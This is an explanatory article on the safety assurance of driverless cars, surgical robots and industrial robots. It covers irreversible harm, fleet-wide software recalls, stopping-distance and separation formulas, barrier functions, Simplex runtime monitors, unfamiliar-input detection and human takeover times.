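# Safety and assurance of AI-driven vehicles, surgical robots and industrial robots

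## Why errors by physical AI systems are hard to undo

Physical AI systems, which engineers also call embodied AI, are machines that sense their surroundings, use software trained on data to choose an action, and carry it out with wheels, blades or motors. They include driverless cars, some surgical robots and a growing share of industrial robots. Their mistakes can injure someone before anyone steps in, and machines that run the same software can all make the same mistake. Both problems complicate assurance, which is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe.

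A driverless car nearing a crossing might predict that a pedestrian will wait at the kerb. If the pedestrian steps out instead, the car may be too close to stop. If the same vision software mislabelled a photograph, a user could simply correct the label. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *From bits to atoms*, a survey of safety research on embodied AI, that a perception model can be harmless on its own and hazardous once it controls motors and brakes, because physical motion can amplify an error before it is corrected. Waymo, the leading US operator of driverless taxis, had a fault of this sort in 2025. According to its filing with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), some cars that had stopped for a school bus set off again while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*,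 2025). Every affected car has since received new software, but an update could not have undone an injury to a child.

Cutting the wrong duct in surgery is harder to undo than deleting the wrong file, which a programmer can restore from a saved version within a minute. To remove a gallbladder, a surgeon closes and cuts the cystic duct, a short tube that joins the gallbladder to the main bile duct. Inflamed tissue can make the two ducts hard to tell apart. If a robot cuts the main duct by mistake, a surgeon can repair it, usually with another operation, but the patient does not get the original duct back.

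In a factory, a robot arm may swing towards a bin just as a worker leans in to clear a jam, and the emergency stop may take effect a fraction of a second after the arm hits the worker. *HarnessPAI* (2026), a paper on programs that direct robots, gives the example of a simulated arm that knocks over a pot and cannot recover, which ends the attempt. An engineer can reset a simulation and run it again, but resetting the factory robot does not undo the worker's injury.

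Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, list three requirements for undoing a software mistake by restoring the earlier digital state exactly. Someone must have recorded that state in full, whoever made the change must be able to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen the change or acted on it. The first two requirements cannot be met for a human body, because nobody has a complete copy of it or could restore it from one.

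People can usually undo a software mistake but often cannot undo a robot's, according to *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of robots that learn from their own experience. That contrast is about the right strength, because some software errors last too. People who read a message still know what it said after it is deleted, and restoring an old copy of a file can wipe out a colleague's later work. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools that AI agents use into five classes of reversibility. They put 115 in the least reversible class and most of the tools in the easier classes. These labels are drafts, and when one of the two authors reviewed a sample with AI help, only about half the ratings matched.

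### Harm, risk and irreversibility

Safety engineers distinguish between hazards, harm, severity and risk. A hazard is a possible source of harm, such as a moving car or a blade near a duct. Harm is the injury or damage, and severity is how bad it is. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. In the simplest version, risk is the sum of each possible harm's probability multiplied by its severity.

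An irreversible action causes harm that nobody can undo, such as a fatal collision or a cut bile duct. It has a point of no return, after which no available action can prevent the harm. For a car, that point depends on speed, reaction time and braking.

Irreversibility and severity are easy to confuse, but an error can have either one without the other. A small surgical scar is permanent but hardly matters. Heavy bleeding can kill within minutes, but if the team clamps the vessel and replaces the blood in time, the patient may recover with no lasting damage. Waghmare and Sufi make the same distinction for software, where an action that someone can later compensate for may still do serious harm in the meantime.

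Irreversibility is worth tracking because it removes a chance to correct errors. Suppose a system errs once in 10,000 operations, and people afterwards catch and fully repair 99 of every 100 errors. Lasting harm then occurs once in a million operations. If repair is impossible, the same error rate produces lasting harm once in 10,000 operations, a hundred times as often. To bring the rate back to one in a million, designers must make errors rarer or catch them before the system acts.

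*Physical AI: A Survey of Models, Learning, Systems, and Open Challenges* (2026) points out that detecting an error prevents harm only if a timely and physically feasible intervention follows. It also warns that a robot can do irreversible harm even when it executes its motions correctly. For example, a surgical robot could make a steady cut through the wrong duct.

Retrying a failed action, the usual remedy in software, can also be harder for a robot. A failed placement may leave a container tilted or half supported, so the second attempt starts from a worse position than the first. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's monograph *Physical AI: Concepts, Techniques, and Challenges* (2026) therefore makes a retry conditional on the remaining resources, the acceptable risk, and some evidence that another attempt would address the cause of the failure.

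### Two forms of blast radius

A fault's blast radius is the number of people and machines it can affect before someone finds and stops it. One form of it is the energy a machine releases at a single place. Kinetic energy is half the mass times the square of the speed, so a two-tonne car carries about 190 kilojoules at 50 km/h and about 770 kilojoules at 100 km/h. A robot arm with a moving mass of 10 kg carries 5 joules at one metre per second.

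Because of that gap, designers of collaborative robots, which share a workspace with people, can try to make the contact itself tolerable. According to Feng and colleagues, the technical specification ISO/TS 15066 lists force, pressure and energy limits for the human body. Such limits would not help a pedestrian hit by a car at motorway speed. Energy is also a poor guide to harm in surgery, because a blade can do great harm with very little energy, and the harm depends almost entirely on where it cuts.

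Many machines can also share one fault. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), attributes this to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, an estimated 100% of which had the defect. Seven human drivers might also misread a row of cones, but each would judge the situation independently, while the cars relied on the same software. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault makes several machines or safeguards fail together.

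Sharing software also helps with the repair. Waymo began sending out the new version on 16 June and had updated every car capable of driverless operation by 29 June, far faster than anyone could retrain several thousand drivers. But errors of the same kind came back. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo then withdrew freeway trips nationwide. The recall that followed covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the entire fleet, compared with 1,212 in the recall eighteen months earlier (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, 2025).

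A larger fleet reveals a rare fault sooner, but it also exposes more people to the fault each day it goes unrepaired. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, cites state data showing 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day. At that rate, a fault that appears in one ride out of 100,000 would occur roughly every two days. In a single car giving fifteen rides a day, it would occur about once every eighteen years. Waymo reportedly wants to grow from roughly 4,000 cars to 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*.

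### How learned components differ from conventional safety software

Machines could kill people long before they contained AI, so engineers developed functional safety, a discipline that deals with random hardware failures and systematic software faults. It works best on functions that someone can state exactly, such as "If the guard door opens, cut power to the motor." An engineer writes the requirement, a programmer turns it into code, and a reviewer can trace each line back to the requirement and test every case.

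A learned component, typically a neural network, learns its behaviour from examples. Nobody can completely define a pedestrian in a way that covers wheelchairs, costumes and people half hidden behind vans, so developers use a large set of labelled images as the specification, which lacks any case the images leave out. Training produces a large number of numerical weights, and a reviewer cannot tell from reading them what the network will do in a given scene.

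Unfamiliar inputs are a further difficulty, because a network that performs well on scenes like its training data can fail on others, sometimes with no sign of uncertainty. *Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from a panel of automotive and robotics engineers, describes a mundane case in which a model trained on high-resolution simulated images fails on a real camera with lower resolution. The paper also notes that the industry is moving towards end-to-end models, in which one network handles everything from perception to planning. These models run more efficiently but are harder to interpret, so they need more testing after development.

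Conventional software also has bugs and gaps in its requirements, so the contrast is easy to overstate. The practical difference is that a learned system can do harm even when nothing is broken. The problem behind the construction-zone recall, for example, could occur without a sensor failure. The panel advises keeping older methods, such as hazard analysis and layered safeguards, and extending them to cover training data and changes in performance over time.

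Designers often add a runtime monitor, a separate component that checks the system while it operates and can override or stop it. The monitor's guarantees hold only under certain assumptions, including that its estimate of the machine's situation is correct. If that estimate comes from the same learned perception system that made the error, the monitor may well miss the error.

### Who decides: levels of driving and surgical autonomy

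The harm a wrong decision can do depends partly on whether a person can catch it. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from 0 to 5. Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017), in *Medical robotics*, noted that medical robots had no such scale and proposed one.

| Level | Driving (SAE) | Surgery (Yang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The human drives; the car may warn or briefly intervene | The robot follows the surgeon's movements |
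| 1 | The car steers or controls speed | The robot guides the tool while the surgeon keeps continuous control |
| 2 | The car does both while the human supervises | The robot performs a task that the surgeon starts, such as a row of stitches |
| 3 | The car does all the driving in set conditions; a human takes over on request | The robot generates strategies; the surgeon selects or approves one |
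| 4 | The car does all the driving in set conditions and needs no human to take over | The robot makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision |
| 5 | The car drives anywhere a human could | The robot performs an entire operation with no human |

The same level number means different things in the two columns. At driving Level 4 nobody in the car needs to pay attention, while at surgical Level 4 a qualified doctor still supervises. An automated driving system (ADS) is a system at SAE Levels 3 to 5, where no human supervises the driving.

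Waymo's taxis operate at Level 4. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that the service covered 14 US cities in September 2026, after openings in Denver, San Diego and Tampa. The car decides when to yield, change lanes or brake. Waymo decides where and in what weather the car may drive, and remote staff can assist a car in difficulty. Most driver-assistance systems in private cars only reach Level 2, where the human is responsible for the driving at all times.

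Surgery is much less automated. A surgeon at a console still steers most surgical robots, and *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (2026), a paper on kidney surgery, describes autonomous operation as largely confined to academic research. It identifies only three earlier studies in which a robot removed a three-dimensional tumour-like mass by itself. However, Yang and colleagues placed some medical devices and procedures at Level 3 in 2017. According to the *Final Report for the Workshop on Robotics & AI in Medicine* (2026), participants expected humans to keep leading complex surgery for the foreseeable future, with robots taking over limited subtasks under supervision.

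A single autonomy level may not show who does what within a task. IEC/TR 60601-4-1, a technical report on medical robots, splits autonomy into generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. *How can reasoning capability empower the AI copilot robot in endoscopic surgery* (2026) uses this split to describe an assistant at Levels 2 to 3. The robot works out small movements, watches the tissue and carries out bounded manoeuvres, while the surgeon chooses the task and can override the robot at any moment. The override protects the patient only if the surgeon sees the error before the blade closes.

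Most factory robots still repeat motions that an engineer programmed, and the main protection is to keep people away or limit the force of contact. Li and colleagues distinguish this automation, which follows fixed sequences in an orderly space, from autonomy, where the machine makes choices that depend on context. A robot that picks varied objects from a shared aisle is partway to autonomy, even if it works only inside a warehouse.

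### Operating limits and fallbacks

Every system now in service is designed for a limited set of roads, weather, speeds, patients or tasks, called its operational design domain (ODD). A company can change these limits faster than it can correct the software. In April 2026 Waymo learned that its cars might slow down and then drive into standing water on higher-speed roads. While it was still working on a final remedy, the company used weather controls and map changes to exclude more places and times with a high flood risk, according to its filing with NHTSA (2026). The recall affected 3,791 units, all of which had the interim update by 20 April, according to the regulator's letter on the recall, NHTSA (2026). The restriction can still fail, because a road can flood where neither the forecast nor the map predicts it.

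A system also needs a fallback for when it can no longer continue safely. A driverless car might pull over to reach its minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state. A lane of fast traffic is a poor place to stop. Cutting power to other machines is not always safe either. The Shanghai monograph points out that an arm holding a load may have to keep supporting it, while a moving platform may need to slow down under control. A surgical robot might retract its instrument, but if the instrument is pressing on a bleeding vessel, it should probably stay in place until a surgeon takes over.

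### Kinds of evidence

Judging whether these protections are good enough takes several kinds of evidence. Theory can establish whether any action could still have prevented a given harm. A company can use statistics to work out how many miles or operations without serious harm it needs before it can call such harm rare. Simulation and track tests show how a car behaves in situations too dangerous or too uncommon to wait for, to the extent that the test resembles the road.

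Laboratory experiments show whether a surgical robot can complete a task on a model, on tissue or in an animal, and how often a person has to help. In robot research more widely, *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* found that only five of the 41 works in one of its comparisons were safety guardrails. The benchmarks it reviews test whether an AI model recognises a hazard or refuses an unsafe instruction, and few measure the damage a robot does while it acts.

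Once AI-driven vehicles are in service, fleet records can show how their crash rate compares with a benchmark, the rate of harm by human drivers on comparable roads. Injury and malfunction reports from hospitals and factories show what goes wrong, but seldom how often, because they rarely include the number of uses. Accident investigators reconstruct why a particular harm occurred. Near misses can serve as leading indicators, which are frequent events that give early warning of rare serious harm. The eleven closed-lane incidents of last autumn are candidates. A safety case then combines such evidence into an argument for release, and the law determines which evidence a regulator can see.

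These sources can seem to disagree when they cover different things. Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and Rivers repeats that figure in the same article that reports the two fleet-wide recalls. Both can be accurate, because the crash figure averages over harm that has already happened, while a recall concerns harm that a known fault could still cause in any car that has it.

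## Stopping before harm becomes unavoidable

A safeguard can prevent a collision only if it acts while the machine can still avoid one. Control engineers study this limit with reachability analysis, which calculates the situations, or states, a machine can reach from its present one, given what its brakes, steering or motors can do. A car's state includes its position and speed, and usually those of the people and vehicles around it.

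*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two sets of states. The constraint set contains every state in which no harm has happened. The safe set is smaller and contains only the states from which the machine can keep avoiding harm. The paper's example is a car two feet from a wall at 100 mph. The car is still in the constraint set because it has not hit anything, but it has left the safe set because it cannot stop in time. It is in an inevitable collision state, from which every available action leads to a crash. The point of no return is the moment a machine enters such a state.

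If braking is the only option, the point at which a collision becomes unavoidable is easy to calculate. A car at speed v that brakes at a rate b needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop, plus whatever it covers during the delay before the brakes act. At 13.4 m/s (30 mph), braking at 7 m/s² takes 12.8 m. A delay of 0.5 seconds adds 6.7 m, for a total of about 19.5 m. With a delay of 1.5 seconds, the total is about 33 m.

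If a person steps out 18 m ahead, neither car can stop in time. The car with the 0.5-second delay brakes over the last 11.3 m and hits the person at about 10 mph. The car with the 1.5-second delay covers the 18 m before its brakes act, so it hits the person at 30 mph. The slower impact has about an eighth of the energy, so a car should still brake hard when it can no longer avoid a collision.

The car can avoid this collision only by slowing down before anyone appears. If a parked van hides the pavement until the car is 18 m away, a car with a 0.5-second delay can approach at about 28 mph and still stop in time. With a 1.5-second delay, the limit is about 19 mph.

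Steering gives the car more ways to escape, but the car must then check that the next lane is empty, and the calculation grows quickly as more vehicles and people enter it. Hobbs and colleagues describe two ways to avoid this calculation. Engineers can calculate a smaller set of safe states in advance, which makes the machine more cautious than is physically necessary. Or the machine can simulate one backup manoeuvre, such as full braking, many times a second, and continue only while the simulation ends safely. Longer simulations are more sensitive to noise and to errors in the model.

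### A safe following distance

A car that had to be safe whatever other drivers did could hardly drive at all. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) gives the example of a car surrounded by others on a highway, where it cannot stop them from steering into it. The paper's model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), aims instead to ensure that the car never causes a collision, provided that other people behave within stated limits. RSS turns five common-sense rules into mathematics, including "Do not hit someone from behind."

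For that rule, the worst case is that the car in front brakes suddenly while the car behind is still accelerating. The minimum gap is

d = max{0, vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − w²/2B}

Here d is the gap, v is the rear car's speed and w is the front car's speed. The rear car's response time is ρ, a is the most it may accelerate during that time, and b is its minimum braking rate afterwards. B is the hardest braking expected of the front car. The terms before the minus sign add up to the rear car's stopping distance, and the last term is the front car's.

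Suppose both cars are travelling at 13.4 m/s. The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² (a) during a response time of 0.5 seconds (ρ), then brakes at 5 m/s² (b), while the front car brakes at 8 m/s² (B). The rear car needs 27.7 m to stop and the front car 11.2 m, so the gap must be at least 16.5 m.

The proof that this rule works is by induction. A car starts its journey at a safe gap. If the gap becomes too short, the car keeps within the limits a and b until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. By the definition of d, no collision can happen in the meantime, so the car is back in a safe situation and the same argument applies to the next stretch of road. The car can also check each neighbour separately and obey the strictest limit, which keeps the computation manageable. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later stated the distance rules as theorems in a formal verification of RSS, including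 a rule for two cars driving towards each other in one lane.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that there may be a crash if the front car brakes harder than B. In the example above, a front car that brakes at 10 m/s² stops in 9 m, and the rear car hits it at about 11 mph. Raising B makes this less likely but lengthens the gap. If B were infinite, the rear car would treat every vehicle ahead as stationary and keep 27.7 m away, and other drivers would probably keep pulling into the space. The researchers want regulators to help set these values. Safety therefore depends partly on four numbers as well as on the car's software, and those numbers need to be supported by evidence about how people brake.

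The formula also assumes that the positions and speeds it is given are correct. RSS deals with sensing errors separately, by having at least two independent subsystems able to detect any object. Real sensors may not be fully independent, since fog can degrade a camera and a laser scanner at the same time. If both miss a pedestrian, the formula can't account for that person. Even a car that follows RSS perfectly can kill someone, because RSS guarantees only that the car won't be responsible for a collision.

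### Separation and contact limits for industrial robots

Industrial robots follow a similar rule. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066, whose requirements are now in the 2025 edition of the industrial robot standard ISO 10218, sets a protective separation distance. If a person comes closer than this distance, the robot must slow down or stop. The formula is

Sp = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

The example below assumes a robot arm moving towards a worker at 1 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and a braking time of 0.3 seconds. It calculates the distances from speeds and times, as *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* does.

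| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sh | Distance the person covers while the robot reacts and brakes | 1.6 m/s × 0.5 s = 0.80 m |
| Sr | Distance the robot covers before it starts to brake | 1.0 m/s × 0.2 s = 0.20 m |
| Ss | Distance the robot covers while braking | ½ × 1.0 m/s × 0.3 s = 0.15 m |
| C | Distance a hand or arm can intrude before the sensor detects it | 0.20 m |
| Zd | Uncertainty about the person's position | 0.05 m |
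| Zr | Uncertainty about the robot's position, typically 0.1 mm | about 0 m |
| Sp | Protective separation distance | 1.40 m |

The 1.6 m/s figure is an assumption about how fast a person moves. According to *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods* (Bricher and Müller, 2025), it applies beyond half a metre when no sensor measures the person's speed, and the assumed speed rises to 2.0 m/s at closer range. A worker running at 3 m/s covers 1.5 m in half a second. That is more than the separation distance in the example, so the worker could reach the arm while it is still moving.

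Delay matters as much here as on the road. Each extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 26 cm to the distance in the example, and neural networks take time to process an image. Bricher and Müller measured the worst-case delay of four deep-learning methods by flashing a lamp and timing how long the robot took to slow down. Delays were longest when the lamp lit up just after the camera had taken a picture, because the system then had to repeat most of its processing. Their prototype shortened the robot's work cycle by up to 15% compared with conventional safety equipment, but they stress that it is not a certified safety system. Wolny, Vock and colleagues (2025), in *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications*, report a similar position across the machinery industry, where companies already use some AI applications of this kind as assistance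 functions that may qualify as safety functions in future.

Another approach permits contact but limits its force and pressure. ISO/TS 15066 requires that unintended contact cause no injury and no more than the onset of pain, so researchers had to find out how much force and pressure it takes to cause pain. *Pain threshold map*, from Germany's statutory accident insurers (DGUV), describes how the University of Mainz used vacuum cushions and similar aids to hold volunteers still while pressing a measuring device against 29 points on their bodies. The university tested 100 people, according to DGUV.

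The Mainz data cover only clamping by a fairly sharp-edged part of the robot. Behrens, Pliske and colleagues point out in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (2022) that the limits for impacts and blunt contacts came from a literature survey and are preliminary, so the team tested 112 volunteers at 28 body locations. To simulate pinching, an operator turned a crank that pressed a contact piece into the body until the volunteer felt slight pain and released it with a switch. To simulate impacts, a pendulum weighing 6.5 or 16.5 kg struck the volunteer repeatedly, with the speed rising by 0.05 m/s each time, or 0.01 m/s for the head. The volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones so that they would not tense up before each blow.

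Doctors ruled out tests on the neck muscle because an impact there could affect vital nerves. Early tests on arms and legs confirmed that pain starts at much lower forces than injury, and the approach relies on that margin. Pain thresholds differed between men and women in some parts of the body, so whoever sets a limit has to specify what share of a mixed workforce it protects.

Other experiments suggest that the published limits are approximate. In *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, a study of 40 men, pain began below the ISO/TS 15066 limits and reached the most the men could bear above them. Very few of the men who reached that maximum had even minor bruising. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* tested 37 people and found that results varied considerably between studies because each had used different contact conditions. The limits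 probably keep contact well short of serious injury for the blunt and semi-sharp surfaces tested. The volunteers could not fall, so these experiments provide little evidence about a worker whom a robot knocks off a step. Only factory injury records can show how the limits perform in practice.

### Barrier functions

A control barrier function applies the same idea to any machine whose motion engineers can describe with equations. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, start from a function h(x), where x is the machine's state. It is positive inside the safe set, zero at the edge and negative outside. They consider machines whose state changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the command, f(x) is what happens without a command and g(x) is the effect of the command. The function h is a control barrier function if some permitted command always satisfies

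∇h(x) · [f(x) + g(x)u] ≥ −α(h(x))

The left side is the rate at which h changes. On the right, α is any strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. The margin h may therefore shrink quickly while it is large, only more slowly as it gets smaller, and not at all at zero. Ames and colleagues prove that a machine that starts in the safe set and always satisfies the inequality never leaves the set, provided h and the controller meet some technical smoothness conditions.

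Suppose a car travelling at 13.4 m/s is 20 m from an obstacle and can brake at up to 7 m/s². Its margin h is the distance left minus the braking distance, or about 7.2 m if we ignore the delay. If α(h) is h per second, the margin may shrink at no more than 7.2 m/s at this moment. At constant speed it would shrink at 13.4 m/s, so the car has to brake at about 3.25 m/s² or harder. When the margin reaches zero, the inequality requires the full 7 m/s².

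In practice the barrier function works as a filter. A learned controller outputs a command, and the filter selects the closest command that satisfies the inequality. This is usually the original command, so the filter changes commands only near the edge of the safe set.

The guarantee depends on the equations being right. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s², its braking distance is 22.4 m instead of 12.8 m. The filter would still calculate a margin of 7.2 m at a point where the car would hit the obstacle at about 10 mph even with immediate full braking. If a child runs towards the car, h shrinks faster than a model with a fixed obstacle predicts.

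Ames and colleagues note that noise and modelling errors can push a machine out of the safe set, and that a controller obeying the inequality will then steer it back. This helps if there is a buffer around the set, but if the set's edge is the pedestrian's body, returning to the set does not undo the injury. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows that under disturbances the guarantee holds only for a relaxed version of the set. Designers therefore have to draw the boundary far enough from the harm that the relaxed set also excludes it.

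### Handing control to a simpler controller

Engineers can often verify a simple emergency manoeuvre, even though nobody can fully verify a large neural network. The Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) credits to a 2001 paper by Lui Sha, takes advantage of this. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts. A high-performance controller, such as a neural network, normally runs the machine, a simple safe controller can replace it, and a runtime monitor determines when to switch.

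One such system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, saved a student F-16 pilot over Arizona in May 2016. The student passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues recount that the instructor, in another aircraft, called three times over the radio for the student to pull up. At the third call, the system rolled the wings level, pulled the nose up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. On the F-16 the system has just one recovery manoeuvre, so engineers could check it thoroughly in advance. The "high-performance controller" here was a human, but the monitor does not depend on what is flying the aircraft.

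This independence is useful for learned systems because a company can retrain the network without proving the safeguard again. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends Simplex as a complement to testing when complete verification isn't feasible. Hobbs and colleagues caution that even with Simplex, engineers still need some confidence in the main controller.

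Later versions remove some of the original restrictions. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) write in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that the safe controller in the traditional design stays in charge permanently once it takes over. Their version can hand control back to the network and retrain it. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) proved in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that even the backup need not be verified beforehand if the system checks its plans during operation. In one of their case studies, neural networks provably prevented collisions within groups of F-16s, even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

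All these proofs assume that the monitor has accurate data on the machine's state. Hobbs and colleagues note that a failed navigation unit could make the F-16 system roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The system therefore checks its inputs and does not activate if a subsystem it needs has failed. This is reasonable with a pilot on board. A driverless car has no pilot, so if its monitor switches off, it needs a second way to stop that does not use the failed sensor.

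The monitor can also intervene when nothing is wrong. During the development of the F-16 system, one pilot said that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. The engineers had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they became uncomfortable. From these tests, the engineers concluded that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. Their first requirement was to do no harm, their second was not to interfere, and their third was to prevent collisions. For a lift door, false alarms matter much less than missed detections, because a false alarm delays passengers by a few seconds while a missed person may be injured.

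In a fleet, the safeguard itself can be a source of common-cause failure. *GURU* notes that in nuclear plants the main concern of this kind is a software fault present in every identical copy, and that the established defence is to use different designs. A fleet operator who installs the same monitor in 4,000 cars has the same problem. The defence would be a monitor whose software is developed separately from the main system's and which, if possible, uses different sensors.

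### Unfamiliar inputs

Because so much depends on perception, developers also try to detect inputs that are unlike a network's training data. A detector typically scores how unfamiliar each image is, and the system slows down or switches to a fallback when the score exceeds a threshold. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out that this helps only if the rest of the system represents the uncertainty and acts on it.

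Detectors are much better at recognising very unfamiliar inputs than slightly unfamiliar ones. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared many detectors on photographs. It measured the probability that a detector gives an unfamiliar image a higher unfamiliarity score than a familiar one, so guessing would achieve 50%. On a large image collection, one of the best methods reached roughly 96% for images very different from the training data, but only about 78% for images that resembled it. For a car, inputs that resemble the training data, such as familiar cones in an unfamiliar arrangement, may well matter more.

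Fang and colleagues (2022) proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that no learning algorithm can detect unfamiliar inputs in every setting, because the training data contain no information about what those inputs will be. They also identified restricted conditions under which detection is possible. A narrow operational design domain may bring a system closer to those conditions, but someone has to show that it does.

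False alarms limit these detectors as well. If a camera takes ten pictures a second and the detector wrongly flags 1% of them, it raises a false alarm every ten seconds on average. Requiring several alarms in a row makes false alarms rarer, but each extra picture adds a tenth of a second, in which a vehicle at 30 mph travels 1.3 m.

### When stopping is the dangerous choice

A parked car stays where it is, so engineers often treat a standstill as a safe state. Hobbs and colleagues list machines that cannot stand still. A fixed-wing aircraft has to circle instead, and a spacecraft has to find an orbit that never crosses another craft's path.

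Even for cars, stopping is safe only in the right place. If a car stops on a railway crossing, a collision may already be inevitable, because a train may need a kilometre or more to stop. The car should therefore wait before the crossing until there is room on the far side. If a fault occurs on the tracks, the car should use whatever control it has left to drive off them. Pulling over can also be the wrong response. In San Francisco in 2023, a driverless Cruise car that had hit a pedestrian dragged her about 20 feet while attempting to pull over.

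A surgical instrument pressing on a bleeding vessel has to stay there. But if the robot locks the instrument in position, the patient's breathing can shift the tissue beneath it and make the pressure too weak or too strong. A suitable fallback would need power and a working force sensor to keep the force steady until the surgeon can control the bleeding another way.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that stopping a balancing robot immediately can also be hazardous. A humanoid needs its motors to stay upright. If a 60 kg humanoid has its centre of mass 0.9 m above the floor, cutting the power releases about 530 joules as it falls, around a hundred times the energy of the slow-moving robot arm described earlier. An emergency-stop button, which protects workers around a fixed arm, could make the humanoid fall on the person who pressed it. A controlled crouch is safer, but it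 relies on the same motors and balance software that may have caused the emergency.

### People as the fallback

Many designs fall back on a human, as a Level 3 driving system does when it asks the person in the driver's seat to take over. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) reports a simulator study in which 26 people used such a system at 70 mph. When it asked them to resume control in non-emergency conditions, they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. At that speed, a car travels about 60 m in 1.9 seconds and about 800 m in 25.7 seconds. Drivers busy with another task took longer, and their times varied more.

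*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combines 129 studies and finds that drivers take over faster in urgent situations and more slowly when they are holding a device or looking at something else. But a driver who has taken the wheel may not yet have understood the scene. In the example with the pedestrian 18 m ahead, the car reaches the person in 1.3 seconds, less than the fastest takeover in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment.

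A handover can therefore deal only with problems the car can predict well in advance, such as the end of a mapped road or a change in the weather, and not with sudden hazards. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping at Level 3, normally gives the driver at least ten seconds to take over before the car begins its own emergency stop. The car has to drive safely during that time, so it still needs its own protection against anything that might happen.

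The driving figures do not carry over directly to surgery, because a surgeon who supervises a robot is usually watching closely. But the distances are far smaller, and a blade moving at 5 mm per second can cross a 3 mm duct in 0.6 seconds. It would make more sense for the robot to pause before it cuts and wait for the surgeon's approval than to rely on the surgeon to stop it midway. According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, an operator may lack the time, information or authority to step in.

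### Acting now or waiting for information

Pausing before an irreversible step has value because the decision can then use later information. Economists call this option value. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop wild land when later knowledge might show that it was worth more intact. They found that people who compare only average outcomes, and ignore what they could learn by waiting, will choose the irreversible option too often. Henry (1974) reached a similar result in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*.

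Suppose a surgical robot is 90% sure that it has found the right duct. Cutting the right duct is worth 10 units and cutting the wrong one is worth −50. Cutting now has an expected value of 9 − 5 = 4, so it is better than not cutting at all. Now suppose an X-ray image would identify the duct with certainty, but taking it would lose 1 unit in time and risk. The robot would then cut only if it had the right duct, for an expected value of 9 − 1 = 8. Waiting for the image is better as long as taking it loses less than 5 units.

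Slowing down beside the parked van follows the same logic. Driving 50 m at 19 mph instead of 30 mph takes about two seconds longer, but the car can still stop if it detects someone there.

The argument is weaker when waiting brings no information, or when delay itself does irreversible harm. A patient who is bleeding heavily may not survive the wait for a better image. The same objection applies to decisions about whole fleets. *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) modelled the release of automated vehicles in the United States and found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers usually saves more lives than waiting for nearly perfect ones, and that the difference could reach hundreds of thousands of lives over several decades. If about 40,000 people a year die on US roads, and driverless cars with half the human death rate took over just 1% of the driving, each year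 of delay would mean about 200 more deaths.

That reply assumes that the cars are safer, which is in doubt before release, and the answer also depends on how safe the acceptance criteria require them to be. It also treats release as a single decision, but a company can start with a few cars on easy roads and pull them back if something goes wrong, as Waymo did when it withdrew freeway trips. A gradual release keeps most of the option value and produces information that waiting would not. But a small fleet on easy roads has few serious crashes even if it is no safer than human drivers, so it can take years to tell whether it is safer.

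## How much experience shows that serious harm is rare

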